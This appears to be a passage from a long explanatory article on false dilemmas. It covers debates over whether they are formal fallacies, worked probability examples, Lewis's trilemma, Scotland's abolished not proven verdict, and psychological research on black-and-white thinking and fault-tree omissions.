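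Tomić (2024), in *Is False Dilemma Really a Formal Fallacy?*, replies that they tested a different argument. The original argument contains nothing about a defence pact, and logicians call an argument a formal fallacy only if it is invalid as given. The truth table supports her, because L ∨ N is false in the one row where the expanded argument fails, so that row is not a counterexample to the original.

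Her other main objection is that the same move would turn *modus ponens* ("if P then Q; P; therefore Q"), a rule about as secure as any in logic, into a fallacy. If the match is off whenever it rains or snows, and it is raining or snowing, then the match is off. If "or sunny" is added to the second premise, the conclusion no longer follows. Any valid argument can be made invalid by weakening a premise it needs, so the result is not specific to false dilemmas.

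Tomić also objects that Conces and Walters examined only disjunctive syllogisms but presented their result as one about false dilemmas. This is partly a disagreement about terms, since they had said they were "not hung up on identifications". But she is right that a constructive dilemma can still hold when an option is added. If either of two kinds of therapy would improve someone's well-being, and exercise would too, adding exercise to the options doesn't change the conclusion. For the same reason, Favorinus had to show that a wife of average looks would bring neither of Bias's misfortunes.

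I think Tomić has the stronger argument about formal fallacies, though Conces and Walters do describe a real mistake. Someone who admits there is a third option and still concludes N from ¬L is reasoning invalidly. But most people who fall for a false dilemma believe there are only two options, and they reason validly from that belief.

### Does an unmentioned option make "A or B" false?

Conces and Walters had also objected to a sentence in Tomić's 2013 paper that called an incomplete disjunction "therefore false". They said that we normally decide whether "A or B" is true by looking at A and B, and that the existence of a third possibility does not settle the matter. Tomić replies that she never thought it did, and that the extra option has to give us reason to reject the one that remains after the speaker rules out the other.

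If "A or B" means only that at least one of the two is true, an either-or claim can be true even when there is a third option. For example, the claim that Finland and Sweden would either remain vulnerable or join NATO turned out to be true, because Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, even if a pact between them had been possible. But a speaker who offers two options often means that no others are available. That claim is false if there is a third option, whatever people eventually choose.

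Arguments about what to do need the stronger claim that there is no other choice. Suppose the customer believes the shop assistant and buys the warranty. It is then true that she either buys the warranty or pays for every repair, simply because she buys the warranty. It is also true that she does not pay for every repair. The argument is therefore sound by the textbook definition, but it gave her no good reason to buy, because she did have other choices.

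When an argument is about what has happened, how much a missing option matters depends on how likely it is. Suppose a lamp won't light because of a single fault. There is a 50% chance that the bulb has failed, a 30% chance that the fuse has blown and a 20% chance of something else. We try a new bulb and the lamp stays dark, so the old bulb wasn't the fault. The fuse had 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points, so its probability rises to 30/50, or 60%. Someone who had accepted "it's the bulb or the fuse" as certain would now put the fuse at 100%.

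In general, if the options exclude one another, the probability of B after ruling out A is P(B) / (1 − P(A)). Suppose the bulb had a 98% chance of being at fault, the fuse 1% and anything else 1%. "The bulb or the fuse" is then 99% likely, compared with 80% in the earlier example. But after we rule out the bulb, the fuse has only a 50% chance of being the cause. Nearly all our confidence in the "or" premise came from the bulb, so we lost it when we learned that the bulb was fine. An omitted possibility that looks negligible beside A may still be as likely as B.

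### Liar, lunatic or Lord

Govier mentions in a footnote that one could work out a similar test for three options, but does not do so. Such a test would require that at least one option holds (A ∨ B ∨ C) and that no two hold together (¬(A ∧ B), ¬(A ∧ C) and ¬(B ∧ C)).

The best-known disputed trichotomy is an argument that C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, popularised in BBC talks during the Second World War. Lewis was answering people who admired Jesus as a moral teacher but did not think he was God. He argued that a mere man who said what Jesus said about himself would have been either a lunatic or a wicked liar, and that anyone who cannot believe Jesus was either must accept that he was the Lord.

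A reliable way to build an exhaustive list is to divide repeatedly into a thing and its negation, a method that Dascal's *Dichotomies and Types of Debate* traces to Plato. Suppose that Jesus did claim to be God. Either the claim was true or it was false, and if it was false, either he knew this or he did not. The first two cases fit "Lord" and "liar", but in the third he was mistaken, which is not the same as being a "lunatic". Lewis thought that a man could not be sane and wrong about something so enormous, and compared such a man to one who says he is a poached egg. He may be right, but that is a further premise about psychology, which the list does not prove.

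The philosopher of religion John Hick disputed the premise that Jesus claimed to be God. He wrote that New Testament scholars broadly agree Jesus made no such claim. On this view the claim is a legend that grew up among his followers, so Lewis's three options don't apply. Paul Little, an American defender of Christianity, had already added "legend" as a fourth option in *Know Why You Believe* (1967) and tried to rule it out, arguing that the Gospels were written while people who had known Jesus were still alive. This makes wholesale invention harder, but followers can come to see a teacher differently within a few decades. Little was right to list the option and argue against it. The argument then depends on historical evidence that Jesus made the claim, which Lewis had assumed he did.

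### Genuine binaries

A statement and its negation always pass Govier's test in classical logic. Dascal is more sceptical. He notes that some logicians dispute even the division into true and false, and he holds that a debater can always dismantle a dichotomy. He cites Plato's *Euthydemus*, where two sophists want Socrates to admit either that he is "knowing" or that he is not. Socrates answers that he knows some things and not others. His answer works because "knowing" does not specify what he is supposed to know. Once that is specified, he either knows it or does not, and it is hard to see how a debater could dismantle that dichotomy.

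Contradictories have a different drawback, which Govier calls the error of vacuity in *More on Dichotomization* (2009). "Everyone is either a theist or not a theist" is true, but the second group includes atheists, agnostics and many Buddhists, so putting someone in it tells us very little. Replacing "not a theist" with "atheist" is more informative, but it gives us two contraries again and leaves out the agnostics. Govier thinks people often go back and forth between the two errors. Words beginning with "un-" make this easier, since "unwise" looks like the plain negation of "wise" although many people are neither.

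William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, described another kind of genuine binary in "The Will to Believe" (1896). He called a choice forced if it cannot be avoided. "Go out with your umbrella or without it" is not forced, because you can stay at home. "Accept this truth or go without it" is forced, because "there is no standing place outside of the alternative". James applied this to religion, arguing that a person who waits for more evidence goes without the benefits of belief as surely as one who rejects religion. But "go without it" covers both doubt and denial, so the forced choice is not between belief and disbelief.

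Sometimes a rule makes a choice binary. Scottish criminal courts used to have three verdicts: guilty, not guilty and not proven. As Scottish Business News' *Scotland’s not proven verdict scrapped in landmark justice reform* explains, "not proven" acquitted the accused just as "not guilty" did, so the three verdicts led to only two outcomes. The Scottish Parliament voted in September 2025 to abolish "not proven", and new trials from 1 January 2026 have only two verdicts.

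In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, the justice secretary, Angela Constance, argues that people widely misunderstood the third verdict and that it could leave a stigma on the accused, while "guilty" and "not guilty" are "unambiguous and clear". The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) defends the not proven verdict as a long-standing safeguard against miscarriages of justice. Jurors can still hold more than two opinions when the law allows only two verdicts. A juror who thinks the accused probably did it, but is not sure enough to convict, must now choose the same verdict as a juror who is certain of the accused's innocence. The choice between the two verdicts is therefore a genuine either-or, but it becomes a false one when someone infers "innocent" from "not guilty".

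Cut-off points work similarly. Doctors class adults with a body mass index of 30 or more as obese, so every adult is either obese or not. Govier accepts that such cut-offs can be useful but shows that they can also do harm. She reports that many North American doctors assigned a sex to infants with ambiguous genitals according to whether the penis was longer than two centimetres, and then operated to make the body fit that sex.

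### When there is no middle, or the middle is wrong

Someone who has learned to distrust either-or claims may start to expect a middle everywhere. Govier herself had discussed a "spectrum" of argument strength with deductive validity at one end, but came to see this as a problem because validity has no degrees. Other differences are differences of kind, and placing them on a scale is misleading. For example, Spinoza identified God with nature. A scale of certainty about where the universe came from would put him with both the dogmatic theists and the militant atheists, but would not show what he believed.

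A middle position may exist and still be wrong. The trick Thouless described, recommending a position merely because it lies midway, is now known as the argument to moderation or the false compromise. Suppose a worker says her employer owes her £1,000 and the employer says he owes nothing. If the payslips show that she is owed £1,000, the halfway figure of £500 is wrong. The halfway figure is also easy to manipulate. If she had claimed £2,000, it would have been £1,000, even though the debt was the same.

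The middle can even be worse than both extremes. A pedestrian may sensibly cross a busy road or stay on the pavement, but should not stop halfway. When splitting the difference is right, it is right for some reason other than being in the middle. For example, two children with equal claims to a cake should get half each because their claims are equal.

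## What psychologists have found about black-and-white thinking since the 1960s

Psychologists have studied at least three things under the heading of black-and-white thinking: a preference for clear categories, coarse judgment of evidence, and acceptance of bad either-or arguments. The customer who was offered a warranty on her washing machine might show any of these. She may say in a questionnaire that she likes clear choices, she may read twenty reviews of the machine and remember only how many were "good" and how many were "bad", or she may accept the shop assistant's argument. These need not go together, since a person who dislikes ambiguity may still ask whether the manufacturer already guarantees the machine. Most of the research measures either the preference for clear categories or the coarse judgment. Very little of it gives people a bad either-or argument and records who accepts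 it.

### Extreme ratings in suicidal and depressed patients

Research on black-and-white thinking began with the study of suicidal people. In 1961 the American psychologist Charles Neuringer tested whether they think more dichotomously than other emotionally disturbed people and people without emotional disturbance. He used the semantic differential, a test in which people rate ideas on scales between opposite adjectives, such as good and bad. He counted ratings near the ends of the scales as dichotomous. Suicidal patients gave more extreme ratings than the undisturbed group, but so did patients with psychosomatic illnesses. Neuringer concluded that dichotomous thinking is common among emotionally disturbed people and not specific to those who are suicidal.

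Later results were mixed. In *The Semantic Differential as an Indicator of Suicidal Behavior and Tendencies*, Blau, Farberow and Grayson collected data from 313 people and found the test inadequate for distinguishing suicidal from non-suicidal behaviour among psychiatric patients. But in *The Thinking Processes in Suicidal Women*, Neuringer reported that highly suicidal women were more likely to have a dichotomous thinking style.

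An extreme rating is a sign of coarse judgment, but it does not show that the person sees only two options. Someone can give her job the worst possible rating and still know that most jobs are middling. Litinsky and Haslam, in *Dichotomous thinking as a sign of suicide risk on the TAT*, used a measure closer to a false dichotomy. They coded the stories that patients told about ambiguous pictures and found that suicidal patients described possibilities as polar opposites more often than non-suicidal patients did. The two groups did not differ on weaker forms of dichotomous thinking. All these studies compared groups, so they cannot show whether the thinking contributes to suicidal feelings or results from them.

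Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist who founded cognitive therapy, came to the subject by studying depression. Beck (1963) complained that most writers treated depression purely as a disorder of mood and paid little attention to how patients think. He drew on interviews with 50 depressed patients in psychotherapy and 31 patients who were not depressed. The depressed patients made systematic errors, such as drawing conclusions without evidence, picking out one bad detail and generalising from a single failure. Beck was observing his own patients and had no independent measure of how often they made each error.

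Beck later added black-and-white thinking to his list of errors. *The Relationship between Depression Severity and Cognitive Errors* gives his 1976 list, which includes "absolutistic dichotomous thinking". Other therapists call it all-or-nothing thinking. A typical case is a student who gets 68% in an exam and decides she is a failure because she did not do brilliantly. She has treated two contraries as the only possibilities, as Bias did with "beautiful or ugly".

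Some of the best evidence that this style matters comes from a trial of cognitive therapy that John Teasdale and colleagues published in 2001. Patients who gave extreme answers on questionnaires were more likely to become depressed again, and therapy reduced such answers. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone (2018), in *In an Absolute State*, note that both positive and negative extremes predicted relapse, over and above the content of the answers. Even a patient who "totally disagrees" that she is worthless may therefore be at greater risk. The trial is good evidence that therapy changes how people answer, but weaker evidence that this change is what prevents relapse, because therapy changes other things as well.

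### Counting words such as "always"

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone looked for the same style in ordinary writing. They counted 19 words that express totality, such as "always", "totally" and "entire", in posts by more than 6,400 members of 63 internet forums. They subtracted phrases such as "not completely", which contain a listed word but don't express an absolutist thought. The listed words made up 0.97% of the text on forums for general chat, asthma, diabetes and cancer, 1.45% on both anxiety and depression forums, and 1.80% on forums for people with suicidal thoughts.

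The reported effect sizes, more than three standard deviations for each comparison with the control forums, cannot describe the differences between individual writers. The study's averages and spreads suggest that a typical member of a depression forum was only about half a standard deviation above a typical control member, so the two groups overlapped a great deal. Forums for people recovering from depression also had raised levels, which led Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone to suggest that absolutist thinking may make people vulnerable to the illness. It could also be a habit that depression leaves behind.

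Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues extended the method to speech in *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression* (2026). They studied 144 German speakers, a third of them with clinical depression, a third with milder symptoms and a third who had never been depressed. Three times a day for two weeks, the participants recorded how they felt and how they were coping, then spoke a thought that might improve their mood. Absolutist words made up 2.12% of what the depressed group said and 1.60% of what the never-depressed group said, again a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. The group with milder symptoms, at 2.03%, did not differ significantly from either of the others.

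Bauer and colleagues also compared each person's speech with their mood over time. When people with raised symptoms used more absolutist words, they tended to feel less depressed at that moment but more depressed 12 to 24 hours later. Sweeping statements may bring temporary relief. But the study was observational, so something else may have caused both the word use and the later mood.

Counting absolutist words also misses much of what makes an either-or claim false. "I always fail" contains one, but it is a sweeping generalisation and not a choice between options. "We can stay or we can leave" may be a false dichotomy even though it contains no absolutist word.

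### Asking people how they think

In 2009 the Japanese psychologist Atsushi Oshio published the Dichotomous Thinking Inventory, a self-report questionnaire on black-and-white thinking. People rate 15 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and their score is the average. The statements form three subscales. "Preference for dichotomy" covers a liking for clear distinctions, for example the view that it is best to make even ambiguous things clear-cut. "Dichotomous belief" covers the view that the world really does divide in two, for example into winners and losers. "Profit-and-loss thinking" covers the wish to sort things by whether they will help or harm oneself.

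An overall score therefore combines a preference for tidy categories, which is not a mistake, with mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that everyone is either a winner or a loser. Govier used this false dichotomy to illustrate options that are not exhaustive.

In *How does framing influence preference for multiple solutions to societal problems?* (2023), Wu, Kremen and Zhao note that researchers have mostly studied dichotomous thinking as a personality trait that predicts mental and personality disorders. They also note that sorting things into two categories saves mental effort and speeds up decisions. Their experiment tested whether a fuller description of a problem would make people favour several solutions over one.

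They randomly assigned 1,432 American adults to read one of four versions of eight problems, including climate change, homelessness and food waste. One version gave neutral facts, and the other three listed several causes, several effects or several solutions. For each problem, participants then chose one of two rival solutions, a combined answer ("Multiple solutions are needed in addition to 1 and 2") or "neither". For climate change, the rival solutions were government action and individual action.

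The versions made no significant difference. Participants who read neutral facts chose the combined answer for 4.60 of the eight problems on average, and those who read about several solutions chose it for 4.58. The averages were 4.20 for several causes and 4.27 for several effects. Average scores on the inventory, which participants completed at the end, were also almost the same in all four groups, ranging from 4.18 to 4.23.

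People with higher inventory scores chose the combined answer slightly less often, but the correlations, between −0.10 and −0.13, leave nearly all the differences between people unexplained. The perceived severity and urgency of the problems predicted their choices better, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.29. Wu and colleagues had not planned these analyses in advance, and the analyses cannot show cause. In three of the four groups, more educated participants chose the combined answer slightly less often, which is some evidence against the view that choosing a single solution is a reasoning error.

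The average inventory score was well above 3.5, the midpoint of the scale, yet on almost every problem more than half of the participants chose the combined answer. A preference for clear categories apparently does not stop people from choosing a third option when it is offered. Because the experiment printed that option on the answer sheet, whereas a false dilemma leaves it out, the results can't show whether people with high scores are worse at thinking of a third option themselves.

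Good reasoning may not reduce black-and-white thinking, although it should if such thinking were mainly a failure of logic. In *The Moderating Effect of Mindfulness on the Mediated Relation Between Critical Thinking*, Su and Shum (2019) gave 287 secondary-school students in Hong Kong a critical-thinking test and a questionnaire about distorted thoughts. One item asked how often in the past week they had seen a situation, person or event in "either-or" terms. Scores on the test and the questionnaire did not correlate significantly.

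This is weak evidence that logic doesn't help. The questionnaire score covered many distortions besides either-or thinking. The researchers had also shortened the test to fit into 25 minutes, and its reliability was only 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which can hide a real relationship. Careful thinkers may also notice more of their own distorted thoughts, and so report more of them.

Rigid dieters tend to think of a diet as either intact or broken, according to Nicholls, Vartanian and colleagues (2025) in *Flexible or rigid control of eating scale*. When they break it, they may give up for the day and overeat, which psychologists call the "what the hell" effect. One biscuit does break a rule against biscuits, so "intact or broken" is a real either-or under a strict rule. The mistake is the premise "if I have broken it, I may as well keep eating".

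Nicholls and colleagues wrote 43 questionnaire items about rigid and flexible dieting and gave them to 450 women. Two items about black-and-white thinking grouped separately from the items about strict rules and worry, and the researchers dropped them because two items are too few for a stable measure. The finished scale therefore measures how rigidly women diet without directly measuring whether they see food in black and white.

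### Sorting evidence into two bins

In *The Binary Bias* (2018), Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil studied how people in general simplify evidence. They gave participants graded evidence, such as scientific reports of effects of different strengths or charts of ratings, and asked them to summarise it. Participants tended to sort the evidence into two bins, for and against, and base their summary on the difference between the bins, giving too little weight to how strong each piece was.

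Suppose two hotels have ten ratings each, on a scale from one to five stars. The first has six ratings of four stars and four of one star, which makes an average of 2.8. The second has four ratings of five stars and six of two stars, an average of 3.2. A person who counts only good and bad ratings will prefer the first hotel, by six good ratings to four, although the second has the higher average. (The hotels are an invented example.)

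Fisher and Keil found the bias across several studies with 1,851 participants, and it also affected people's decisions about health, money and public policy. The researchers controlled the evidence that people saw, so the studies support a causal claim about how the pattern of evidence affects people's summaries of it. They did not test arguments, and a person who sorts every hotel rating into "good" or "bad" loses information about the middle but may still reject the claim that every hotel is one or the other.

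### The car that will not start

In the experiment that bears most directly on missing options, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980, *Facts vs. Fears*) showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The failure was a car that would not start. The students imagined 100 trips delayed for this reason and estimated how many delays each branch had caused.

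One group saw six named branches and a seventh, "all other problems". Two more groups saw diagrams with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". These were the average estimates:

| Cause | Full diagram (93 students) | Short diagram A (29 students) | Short diagram B (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
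| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief, such as vandalism | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The last row shows the share that "all other problems" should have received with the removed branches added to it, based on the estimates of the students who saw the full diagram. For diagram A, this is 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8%. The students who saw diagram A gave "all other problems" 14.0%, less than a third of that.

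The students who saw diagram A answered almost exactly as if the missing causes did not exist. If we drop those causes from the full diagram and scale up its other estimates to total 100%, the battery gets 43.2% and "all other problems" gets 12.8%. These students gave 43.2% and 14.0%. The students who saw diagram B did a little better, giving "all other problems" 22.7% when scaling up alone would have produced 16.7%.

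An oversight like this would make a false dilemma more convincing. If a mechanic rules out the battery, the formula used earlier for the lamp gives the fuel system a 26% chance of being the cause using the estimates from the full diagram (19.3 / 73.6), and a 54% chance using those from diagram A (30.9 / 56.8). The students did not judge an argument, but a person with the second set of estimates would be much more willing to accept "it's the battery or the fuel, and it isn't the battery, so it's the fuel".

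A second study produced the same result, and people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all. Slovic and colleagues then repeated the task with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. The 16 mechanics who saw diagram A gave "all other problems" 21.5%, compared with the 44.1% implied by the estimates of 13 mechanics who saw the full diagram. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. On these figures the mechanics did somewhat better than the students, since they gave about half the implied percentage, though both groups of mechanics were small.

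The explanation Slovic and colleagues favoured was availability, the tendency to judge a thing likely if it comes easily to mind. Causes come to mind less easily when their branch has been removed from the diagram. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two alternatives. One was ambiguity, since people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to and so count some missing causes under the branches they can see. The other was credibility, since people may assume that anyone drawing up a serious diagram would have listed the important causes.

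Russo and Kolzow found that availability was a broad problem and that ambiguity could add to it, but they could trace none of the effect to credibility. The credibility result matters for false dilemmas because a listener might reasonably assume that an honest speaker would have mentioned a good third option. In the car task, at least, people seem to have overlooked the missing causes without making that assumption.

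Craig Fox and Robert Clemen's *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) offers another explanation. They suggest that people start by giving every listed option an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know, so removing branches would change the starting point. In five studies, they found that people's probabilities depended on how the researchers had divided up the possibilities.

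But this cannot fully explain the car experiment. Equal shares would give each branch of a four-branch diagram 25%. Students who started there and moved too little towards 46.8% should have ended between 25% and 46.8%, but they ended at 14.0%. The students who saw diagram B and the mechanics also ended below 25%. They must have moved away from the right answer, which makes sense if few of the missing causes came to mind.

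Fox and Clemen also found that the bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject. Expertise in judging probabilities helped less, since even leading specialists in decision analysis showed the bias.
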